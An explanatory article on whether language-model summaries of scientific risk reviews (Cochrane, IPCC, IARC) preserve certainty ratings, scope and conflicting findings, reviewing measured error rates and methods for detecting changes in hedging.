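# Checking Whether LLM Summaries of Scientific Risk Evidence Keep Its Uncertainty and Disagreements

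## What must a summary of a scientific risk review preserve?

A scientific risk review is a structured assessment of the evidence on a hazard, exposure, technology or treatment, which experts write to inform decisions. The reviewers gather the relevant studies, judge their quality and set out what the studies jointly support. They also state how certain they are, which people and conditions a finding covers, and where the studies disagree. Many people who act on a review read only a summary, which a large language model (LLM) may now write. Such a summary can leave readers more certain than the reviewers were, even if it reproduces every number correctly.

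### Who writes risk reviews and who acts on them

Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, reviews the effects of treatments, and the panels that write clinical guidelines draw on its work. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research every five to seven years and describes its assessments as a key input into international climate negotiations. Its drafts go through several rounds of criticism, and it invited outside experts to review the first draft of its next volume on physical science between 10 August and 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issues scientific opinions on additives, pesticides and contaminants in food, and the European Commission and EU member states use these opinions when they set rules.

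The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), publishes monographs on whether agents such as chemicals, viruses and occupations can cause cancer. According to The Cancer Atlas' *Risk Factors*, IARC has evaluated more than 1,040 agents since 1971. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems, with contributions from over 100 experts. The nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in the United Kingdom, mandated the report series.

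Several of these bodies leave the decision to others. In the preamble to its monograph on two industrial chemicals, *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), IARC explains that governments use its evaluations in their own risk assessments and that it makes no recommendations on regulation. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise points out in a notice that the *International AI safety report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations. Such reviewers supply a judgement of how strong the evidence is and what it covers, and a summary that omits this judgement loses most of what governments asked for.

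### How reviewers express certainty

Suppose that reviewers examine six cohort studies of an industrial solvent and kidney cancer, each of which followed people over time and compared how often exposed and unexposed people developed the disease. Four of the studies, all of highly exposed workers, report a raised risk, and the other two report no increase. The reviewers pool the results into a single estimate, a relative risk of 1.2 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.5, and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. This example is invented, but each element has counterparts in real reviews.

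A relative risk of 1.2 means that kidney cancer is 1.2 times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. If 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people developed the disease, the estimate would mean 12 in every 1,000 exposed people (10 × 1.2), with an interval from 9.5 to 15. IARC describes the interval as the range of values that chance alone could easily produce. Here it includes a slight reduction, no effect and a 50% increase. Small studies give wide intervals. The interval does not account for errors in how investigators chose participants or measured exposure, so a large study with a serious flaw can yield a precise but wrong estimate.

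Cochrane reviewers therefore add a second judgement, using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain the system in Cochrane's handbook, in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, and report that over 100 organisations have adopted it. In GRADE, certainty means how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. Reviewers rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome separately, so a review of one drug may report high certainty about its effect on pain and very low certainty about its effect on strokes.

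The starting rating depends on the design of the studies. Evidence from randomised trials, in which investigators assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Observational evidence, which includes cohort studies, normally starts at low, because exposed people may differ from unexposed people in other ways that affect their health. Five concerns can then lower the rating, usually by one level if the concern is serious and two if it is very serious.

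| Reason for downgrading | What worries the reviewers | Example from Schünemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the design or conduct of the studies | In the only study of back surgery in one analysis, the surgeon rated the outcome, knowing who had had the operation |
| Inconsistency | Results differ widely and nobody can explain why | Estimates of how far probiotics shorten diarrhoea vary considerably between trials |
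| Indirectness | The studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question | Most participants in trials on heart disease also have diabetes |
| Imprecision | Few participants or few events, hence a wide interval | An interval for older children on probiotics includes both appreciable benefit and harm |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared | 14 small trials of a haemorrhoid treatment, most with heavy sponsor involvement, all looking favourable |

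Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. Bicycle helmets cut the odds of head injury by about two thirds in a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of studies), and Schünemann and colleagues consider that large enough for a moderate rating. GRADE's guidance suggests a relative risk above 2 before reviewers raise a rating for size, and the solvent's 1.2 is far below that. The interval also includes both no effect and values above 1.25, a rough marker of appreciable harm, so a stricter panel could defend a rating of very low.

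These ratings have their own wording. In a Cochrane table on children who take antibiotics, probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea in those under five (relative risk 0.41, interval 0.29 to 0.55), where certainty is moderate, and "may" decrease it in older children (relative risk 0.81, interval 0.53 to 1.21), where certainty is low. A summary stating that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics would merge the two age groups and delete both hedges. Paraphrase can change even the official definitions. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, explains "very low" to mean that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*, a Japanese position paper, omits "likely" and explains the same level to mean that the panel believes the true effect "differs greatly" from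 the estimate.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for IPCC authors to use. The first expresses confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. There is no fixed formula, but confidence increases with more evidence and more agreement. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and assign no confidence level. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a chance of about 50%.

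Probabilities belong to the second scale, which gives each likelihood term a numerical range.

| IPCC likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so whatever is very likely is also likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, because the phrase implies some knowledge of the odds. They also let authors omit the confidence level beside a probability when confidence is high or very high. A summary that shortens "likely (medium confidence)" to "likely" therefore presents a medium-confidence finding in the form reserved for findings with high or very high confidence.

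*Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, records complaints that authors applied the framework for expressing certainty inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. A careful summary can therefore preserve the certainty expressed in a review, but it cannot correct terms that the reviewers chose carelessly.

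A single sentence often states both how certain a finding is and where it applies. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) uses an example from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report about aerosols, fine particles in the air, in ice cores. The IPCC has high confidence that aerosols rose from 1700 until the last quarter of the twentieth century and then fell where emissions from the northern mid-latitudes influence the cores, but low confidence in systematic changes in other parts of the world. Shortening this to "aerosols rose until the late twentieth century and then fell (high confidence)" would apply the high confidence to the whole planet.

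### Hazard and risk

Readers can also misunderstand what a rating measures. IARC defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The monographs identify hazards, and in 2019 the agency changed the series title to make this clear, replacing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" with "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

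IARC's experts weigh studies of cancer in humans, studies in animals and evidence on biological mechanisms, and then classify the agent as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). The groups rank the strength of the evidence, and the size of the effect is a separate finding. Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, which does not mean they are equally dangerous, though Clínic Barcelona's *Processed meat and cancer* recalls that many people thought it did. According to Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*, a news report on the decision, IARC estimated that each 50-gram portion eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, and it did not compare the level of risk between products in a group. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) still explains that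 the categories do not measure how likely cancer is at a given exposure.

The opposite error is to read Group 3 as a finding that an agent is safe. IARC warns that the classification often means that the agent's potential to cause cancer is unknown and that research has large gaps. Even an evaluation of "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" covers only the cancer sites, populations, exposure levels and lengths of observation in the available studies.

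Similar words can mean different things in different reviews. IARC uses "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic only to rank the strength of evidence, with no numerical meaning. "Likely" in an IPCC report means a probability of at least about 66%. "Probably decreases" in a Cochrane table means moderate certainty in an estimate. The IPCC uses "limited evidence" to rate the type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence. IARC uses the same phrase when a causal interpretation of a positive association is credible but the experts could not rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. A summary that draws on more than one review therefore has to state the scale each term belongs to.

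In the solvent case, the hazard question is whether the solvent can cause kidney cancer at all, and the risk question is how many extra cancers a given exposure would cause. The evidence on the hazard is weak, but even if it were stronger, an office worker exposed to traces of the vapour could not tell from it alone whether to worry.

### Why studies conflict

Chance alone may explain why two of the six solvent studies found no raised risk. Random variation affects small studies most. If the true relative risk were 1.2, one study with few cases of kidney cancer could easily miss it, and another could report a much larger increase.

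Results can also differ because they come from different people or doses, and each can be correct for its own group or dose. Schünemann and colleagues cite a review of the painkiller rofecoxib in which the relative risk of cardiovascular events was 1.33 (interval 1.00 to 1.79) at doses under 25 milligrams a day and 2.19 (1.64 to 2.91) above that. They also describe an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which benefits patients with symptoms and severe narrowing if the surgeon is skilled, but appears harmful in patients with mild narrowing and no symptoms. An average over both groups would not describe either one. Results also depend on how long a study follows people. The interval between first exposure and clinical cancer is sometimes longer than 20 years, so IARC does not accept latency periods much shorter than about 30 years as evidence that an agent is harmless. A solvent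 study that stopped after a decade might miss cancers that appeared later.

Bias is a third source of conflict. IARC distinguishes selection bias, where exposure or illness influences who enters or stays in a study; information bias, where investigators measure exposure or disease inaccurately; and confounding, where another factor accounts for the association. If workers who handled the solvent also smoked more, smoking could raise their rate of kidney cancer and make the solvent appear to be the cause. Bias can hide a real effect as well as create a false one, so a null result deserves the same scrutiny as a positive one.

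Experts may also interpret the same studies differently. IARC's working groups seek consensus, which the agency defines as broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity. When substantial differences remain, the monograph may include the alternative interpretations, their scientific rationale and the relative support for each. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to decide early where they may need to describe a range of views instead of a collective one, and warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The committee may already have left out some of the disagreement before a summariser reads the text, and a minority interpretation may appear only in a subordinate clause or a paragraph deep in the chapter.

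How a summary should report conflicting results depends on the cause of the conflict. If reviewers can explain it by dose or population, they may report the groups separately, and the summary should then keep them separate. If they can't explain it, the conflict lowers the certainty rating. A summary that gives the rating without the reason hides the disagreement, because "low certainty" could also describe six small studies that agree. Counting four studies against two doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the count leaves out the studies' size and quality. In the solvent case, the high exposure of the four positive groups suggests that dose matters, but with six studies the reviewers cannot exclude chance or bias.

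### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source, the document or documents it is meant to represent. It does not depend on whether the source is right. Suppose that large new studies eventually prove that the solvent causes kidney cancer. A summary of the present review that had already said so would turn out to be true, but it would still have been unfaithful, because the reviewers had no grounds for the claim and did not make it. A summary can also be faithful to a flawed review and repeat its flaws, so a high faithfulness score is no evidence that the reviewers did good work. Checking faithfulness requires only the summary and the source, while checking truth requires knowing the state of the world, or at least the whole literature.

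A summary can depart from its source by adding content or leaving it out. A hallucination is content in the summary that the source does not support, such as an invented study. This includes true statements that the source does not support, although people often use the word for any false statement by a language model. An omission occurs when the summary leaves out something in the source that a reader needs to reach the right conclusion.

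The last clause of that definition matters because every summary leaves things out. Lu collected 612 conclusions from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and the passages behind them. The passages averaged 1,654 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the conclusions 62, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Experts had written those passages as summaries of research papers. Cochrane's reviewers also select, including at most seven outcomes in a "Summary of findings" table. Whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on what the reader has to decide, and two competent people may disagree about it. It is usually easier to settle whether a claim is a hallucination, since the source either supports it or doesn't.

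The certainty and scope of a claim are especially easy to lose when a review is summarised. Certainty is the level of confidence that the source reports for a finding, whether in words, on a formal scale or as an interval. Scope is the set of people, doses, settings and times to which the finding applies. A summary overgeneralises when it makes a claim broader in scope than the source does. A summary can also lose conflicting findings, meaning results on the same question that point to different conclusions. This can happen even when it correctly reports every study it mentions, because conflict is a property of the evidence as a whole.

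"The solvent causes kidney cancer" fails on all of these counts. It presents a low-certainty association as an established cause, extends a pattern seen in highly exposed workers to everybody, and omits the two studies that found no association. Most readers with the review beside them would notice. The omissions are harder to catch in "Four cohort studies found a raised risk of kidney cancer in workers exposed to the solvent," because a checker who looked up each fact would find support for it. The reader would not learn that two other studies disagree, that the workers' exposure was high, or that the pooled interval is compatible with no effect.

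A summary that preserves the review's uncertainty and disagreements could read: "The solvent may raise the risk of kidney cancer, but the evidence is of low certainty. Across six cohort studies the pooled relative risk was 1.2 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.5), which is compatible with no increase. Four studies, all of highly exposed workers, found a raised risk; two found none." If space is short, it could read: "Low-certainty evidence suggests that the solvent may raise kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers, but two of six studies found no increase." This version omits the estimate and its interval, which a newspaper reader probably doesn't need but an official setting an exposure limit does.

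## What errors do language models make when they summarise evidence, and how often?

A summary of the solvent review can misrepresent it in at least eight ways. Most studies of language models count only some of these errors, and widened scope and hidden disagreement usually need separate tests. The table gives an invented example of each error. For the last row, suppose that the two studies that found no increase ended after ten years, perhaps too early for many of the cancers to appear.

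| Error | Line in a summary of the solvent review | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "A study of dry cleaners also found a raised risk." | The review contains no such study |
| Reversed direction | "Exposed workers had less kidney cancer than other people." | The pooled estimate is above 1 |
| Dropped caveat | "The pooled relative risk was 1.2." | The interval and the low certainty rating are missing |
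| Raised or lowered certainty | "The solvent probably raises the risk," or "The studies tell us nothing about the risk." | Low certainty calls for "may" |
| Widened scope | "The solvent may raise the risk in anyone who breathes it." | The studies that found a raised risk covered only highly exposed workers |
| Association turned into cause | "The solvent gave two more workers in every 1,000 kidney cancer." | Smoking or another difference between the groups could explain the excess |
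| Hidden disagreement | "Cohort studies link the solvent with kidney cancer." | Two of the six found no increase |
| False balance | "Studies are split on whether the solvent is harmful." | The line gives short studies the same weight as long ones |

The rows overlap. For example, the line about cohort studies also drops the caveat about certainty, so whoever counts the errors has to decide whether it contains one or two.

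Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, made an early attempt to classify the errors that medical experts noticed in model-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. They called a mismatch in confidence between summary and source a "certainty illusion". In their example, a review's abstract reported moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure inside the brain's blood vessels to ordinary treatment raises the short-term risk of stroke and death. The model's summary expressed low confidence in this finding, which played down the danger. Another summary left out the type of dementia a review covered, which made the conclusion broader. A third called antipsychotic drugs effective against psychosis in dementia, although the reviewers had found a negligible effect.

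### Why omissions are harder to detect than inventions

To look for invented claims, a checker checks whether the source supports each statement in the summary. The summary doesn't show what it left out, so to look for omissions the checker has to read the whole source, list the points that matter to the reader, and then search the summary for each one.

Many automatic scores also fail to penalise omissions. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split summaries of cancer papers into single facts and check each fact against the original paper's title and abstract. The faithfulness score depends only on facts that are in the summary, so a summary consisting of one correct sentence would get full marks.

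Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MiraMind*, collected 115 abstracts of psychiatric Cochrane reviews and asked models to summarise the main results, including their direction, size and certainty. They measured recall, the share of the points experts annotated in the abstract that the summary covers. Recall exposes omissions, but a summary could add an unsupported recommendation and still get full recall, so detecting such additions requires a second score.

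### Measured rates

Tang and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, parts of the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews and asked for four-sentence summaries. Six experts, one for each medical field, rated the summaries. ChatGPT did best when it received only the objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained a factual inconsistency, and the experts rated more than 75% as comprehensive. When ChatGPT received the whole abstract except the authors' conclusions, it made more errors and missed more important points. The experts found no wholly invented statements in ChatGPT's summaries, and they thought potential harm to patients would come mainly from misinterpretation and missing information. Both models are long out of date, and the texts they summarised were only a few hundred words long.

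Newer models did worse on a stricter test. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) took 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for three audiences (clinicians, patients, and the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment), producing 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only seven fields of each registry record, add no outside information and acknowledge missing data.

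One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims scored worst, with a mean of 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Selective reporting and the handling of statistics both averaged about 2.7. A mean of 1.55 implies that at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest mark, and more if any scored 3. The pattern was broadly similar across the three models. With so few summaries and a single annotator, the exact figure is uncertain, but unsupported claims were clearly common.

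Williams then tried to reduce the errors by giving the models more to read. For each trial, a search program picked ten abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It favoured papers connected to the trial in a knowledge graph, here a map of which papers mention which drugs and diseases. The models could use the abstracts as background but could take claims only from the registry record. For each sentence, an automatic scorer estimated the probability that the record entails it.

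The share of sentences that scored above 50% rose by 0.013, or about one sentence in 77. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a gain this small is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but few readers would notice it. The gain is also poor evidence that unsupported claims became rarer, because the scorer's results had almost no correlation with the annotator's marks for such claims (−0.058), and the annotator did not mark any summaries from the retrieval experiment.

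*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (Kokkas, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer fabrications. The researchers chose 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. The evidence on this question conflicts. Four models read each paper in full and filled in a template of 77 questions. Three experts per paper answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge. The researchers compared 75 free-text answers from each model with the experts' combined answers, and used the papers to classify the differences.

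| Model | Answers with an omission (of 75) | Answers with a hallucination or distortion | Answers with supported points that the experts had not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

Between 85% and 91% of the answers omitted something, but the standard was strict because each answer had to match the combined notes of three specialists, who often picked different points. Most omissions were differences of emphasis. The omissions were more serious in answers about methods, where the models often failed to comment on sample size and mentioned possible errors in the papers less often than the specialists did. Reviewers need these details to judge certainty. The smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, also misread a table of results and reported that a study lacked appropriate controls when it had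 them, so it judged the evidence to be weaker than it was.

The models rarely noticed when a paper contradicted itself unless they were given only the relevant passages. Human readers had identified 13 contradictions, most of which mattered little to the paper's reliability, and no model found more than one of them in the full texts. Given only those passages, three of the four models found between 9 and 12. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no results.

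Counting hallucinations also misses errors of judgement about the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations in its 75 answers, yet it applied the criteria for causation much more generously than the experts. It gave 8 out of 10 on the causal criteria to a paper that only correlated changes in mouse populations with the incidence of breast cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same paper 10. In the solvent example, the equivalent error would be to report an association as a cause.

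### Why the rates disagree

Much of the difference between the two 2026 studies' results probably comes from how they defined an error. Williams compared each summary with seven registry fields, so a sentence on how a drug works counted as unsupported if that information was not in the record, even if it was true. Kokkas and colleagues compared answers with full papers, which contain much more background, and accepted some additions based on general knowledge of the field. For example, they classed as a supported addition the point that genetic material can degrade in preserved tissue, which might affect tests for the virus. Under Williams' rules, that point would have been an error unless it was in the source.

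Error rates also depend on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted, since a low rate per sentence can produce a high rate per summary. Asgari and colleagues (2025), cited by Williams, found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from summaries of clinical text. Williams' annotator marked whole summaries, where a single unsupported claim can lower the score. If 5% of claims were unsupported and the errors occurred independently, about 54% of summaries with 15 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

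Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both studies, so newer models cannot explain the contrast between them. It gave two flawed answers out of 75 in one study, but in the other it tended to make unsupported claims, as the models there generally did. In Williams' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had much the same profile as the considerably older GPT-4o. Model size did seem to matter in the study by Kokkas and colleagues, where the two larger models had no hallucinations or distortions in their free-text answers and the two smaller ones had nine in total. Kokkas and colleagues also ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which may have helped. All of these models now have stronger successors, whose error rates may be lower.

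Kokkas and colleagues suggest that their template kept hallucinations rare, but they did not run the models without it. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) compared summaries written with and without a structured prompt, for a newsletter that summarises clinical trials for doctors. They gave OpenAI models the abstracts of 96 trials, first with only an instruction to summarise and then with a prompt that named the details to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract did not report.

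| Detail of the trial | Correct with the bare prompt | Correct with the structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment patients received) | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

A detail counted as correct only if it was both present and accurate, so the gain may consist largely of details that the models had previously left out. With the structured prompt, 4.2% of summaries still contained information that was not in the abstract. Zorcic and colleagues report no matching figure for the bare prompt, so it is unclear whether the structured prompt reduced inventions at all. When one of them checked 30 summaries from autumn 2025, the hallucination rate ranged from 0% to 6.7% depending on the detail.

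Templates therefore look promising for reducing omissions, at least of the details they name. Zorcic and colleagues did not measure any details about the certainty of a result. Williams' prompts told the models what each audience needed and forbade outside information, but the models still made unsupported claims. Specific questions about a paper may constrain a model more than a general instruction to stay within the source, but no study here has compared the two on the same documents.

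### How human summaries compare

Human writers also depart from their sources, and in some studies they appear to do so more often than models. Stenzl and colleagues report that 9.6% of the facts in model-written summaries of prostate cancer research were hallucinations, compared with 40.6% in plain-language summaries by humans. However, the two sets summarised different papers, and the models' summaries were for scientists while the human ones were for lay readers. Human authors often add context for lay readers, and the checkers, who had only the title and abstract, counted any context they could not find there as hallucination. Tang and colleagues had the same problem. Their experts found fabrication errors at a rate of 28% in conclusions written by Cochrane's own authors, but checked these conclusions only against the abstracts. In at least one case, the full review contained the missing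 support.

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) evaluated ChatGPT-4o and published human summaries of the same 18 recent reviews. ChatGPT-4o wrote its summaries from the reviews' abstracts in December 2024. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed all the summaries against a checklist, without knowing which were which. They judged that the limitations of the evidence were described sufficiently in 64% of assessments for ChatGPT-4o and 36% for the human summaries. They judged that the results were described sufficiently in 94% and 61% of assessments, respectively.

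ChatGPT-4o had an advantage in this trial because its prompt followed Cochrane's guidance closely, and the researchers had refined it after earlier versions led the model to hallucinate, omit content or alter the meaning. The human authors may not have worked from the same guidance. Writers often get little guidance, and *ReLay* (2026) cites a survey in which only 5.1% of leading health journals gave written instructions for plain-language summaries. The checklist also had no item for factual errors. Even so, the model's summaries fell short on limitations in more than a third of assessments, which is a high rate because readers need the limitations to judge how far to trust a review.

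Two other studies of text for lay readers did examine accuracy. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, two raters gave full marks for factual accuracy to 79–82% of the model's summaries and 62–71% of the original ones. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), which reports on a shared test of systems that rewrite abstracts, found that the most fluent systems were generally also highly factual, but warns that their remaining errors may be more insidious if users come to trust systems that are usually right.

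In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to write one literature summary each and to judge other specialists' summaries alongside those of three models, without knowing who wrote which. The specialists averaged 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, and the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet, averaged 9.12. Sonnet lost the fewest points for hallucinated content, while the specialists lost the fewest for misinterpreting the literature and for missing important concepts. The judges preferred the specialists' summaries in 26 of 50 comparisons. Sonnet's overall scores did not differ significantly from the specialists', though a study with ten questions could easily miss a modest difference.

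Assessors can also disagree widely about the same text. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two people and three versions of ChatGPT summarised 15 papers. Both assessors found more errors in ChatGPT's summaries than in the human ones, but they differed on how many. One found no errors in 64% of ChatGPT's summaries, the other in only 36%. For the human summaries, the figures were 83% and 73%. Both noted that ChatGPT discussed the quality and context of the research much more often than the human writers did, but it sometimes did so wrongly. GPT-5 warned of "selection bias" in 6 of its 15 summaries where the correct term was publication bias. It also once summarised a paper on human papillomavirus instead of the assigned one on jaw disorders. The rates that Williams and Zorcic and colleagues report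 each rest on a single annotator, and a stricter or more lenient one might have changed them just as much.

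## How can the certainty of a claim be measured in its wording?

Counting cautious words is the simplest way to look for changes such as "may raise the risk" becoming "raises the risk". Later methods rate how certain a whole sentence sounds, and the most demanding ones compare each claim with the original claim.

### Counting hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a claim. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) measured how often ten hedges ("may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely") appear in abstracts from a collection of 44,946 papers at four machine-learning conferences. The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1.45 afterwards. The average abstract has 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge for every three abstracts to one for every four. Assertive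 words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

Jang and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with LLMs removing caution from authors' prose. They argue that assertive words should also have become more common if researchers had simply become more confident. Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers in both periods, so a change in the mix of conferences does not explain the result.

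However, the researchers did not identify which abstracts an LLM had helped to write. Comparing two periods also cannot separate the effect of LLMs from other changes, including a decline that began earlier. The researchers cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues (2025) that LLMs had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held for the later papers and everyone else wrote as before, the modified abstracts would have had to lose almost all their hedges to account for the overall drop. Either LLM use was more common at these conferences, which is plausible, or something else also reduced hedging.

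The counts also do not show that the abstracts became overconfident, because nobody compared them with the results in the papers. The right amount of hedging depends on the evidence and the field. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), hedges are nearly universal in most fields but less common in two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, possibly because formal mathematical results do not need them.

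A word list also misses much of the language of risk reviews. The ten words do not include "probably", which Cochrane uses for moderate certainty, and none of them appears in "The evidence is of low certainty". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead prompts a language model to extract any hedging phrase, including unusual ones such as "sounds familiar". This finds more hedges, but counting them still does not measure how much doubt each one conveys. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) also cites work by Eikema and colleagues (2025) that found considerable inconsistencies in models' hedging vocabulary.

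### Rating sentences and pairing findings

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested how well counting hedges from a list measures a sentence's certainty. They trained annotators to rate the certainty of findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at 0.55, so it accounted for only about 30% of their variation (0.55²). One sentence in their data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt but contains none of the listed hedges.

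The annotators also marked what the doubt was about, such as a number, the size of an effect, the probability that something is true or what people should do. Sentences that expressed doubt about probability or what to do received much lower overall certainty ratings, while doubt about a number or the size of an effect made little difference. Deleting "approximately" therefore usually matters less than deleting "possibly", although counting hedges could give both deletions the same weight.

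Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions for unseen findings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the annotators' ratings. A statistical model that used only the frequency of each hedge word had a correlation of −0.02, partly because most findings contain no hedge.

To detect a change in certainty, researchers also need to know which sentence restates which finding. Pei and Jurgens paired sentences that shared enough words, which misses paraphrases. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, built a set of 6,000 pairs to train models to match findings. Each pair links a finding in a paper to a sentence in a news story or tweet and has a score from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same).

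General similarity measures can fail badly at identifying sentences that make the same claim. A standard model gave one pair of sentences about the sweetener erythritol and abdominal fat a similarity of 0.88 out of 1, but the annotators gave the pair the lowest score for matching information. The paper's sentence was about how consistent the results were, while the news sentence compared erythritol levels in two groups of young adults. Any difference in certainty between these sentences would be meaningless because they make different claims.

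Pei and Jurgens found that news stories expressed less certainty than abstracts did about the same findings. Wright and colleagues, who used findings from whole papers, found this too, but they also found that journalists overstated findings from the papers' limitations sections. A check that compares a summary only with the abstract would miss such overstatement.

For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people rate both sides of about 800 of these pairs on a four-point certainty scale. The rating changed in 60% of pairs, rising in about 33% and falling in about 27%. Some of these changes are probably noise. Annotators rated each finding separately, and the average correlation between two annotators' ratings was only 0.44, so even an unchanged sentence could have received two different ratings.

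### Comparing two texts directly

Newer work avoids separate ratings. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that the SciBERT raters scored most sentences so high that the scores could barely rise when the wording became more certain. When an edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support", one rater's score moved only from 0.997 to 0.999.

Belem and colleagues instead give a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, the original and the rewritten text without saying which is which. The model rates which text states the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It rates each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counts as a tie if the two ratings favor different texts.

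To validate the method, the researchers asked 129 people to judge 240 pairs in the same way. The people agreed only weakly with each other (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model's rank correlation with the group's average judgement was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore at least as good as a single human rater, but single raters are not very reliable on this task.

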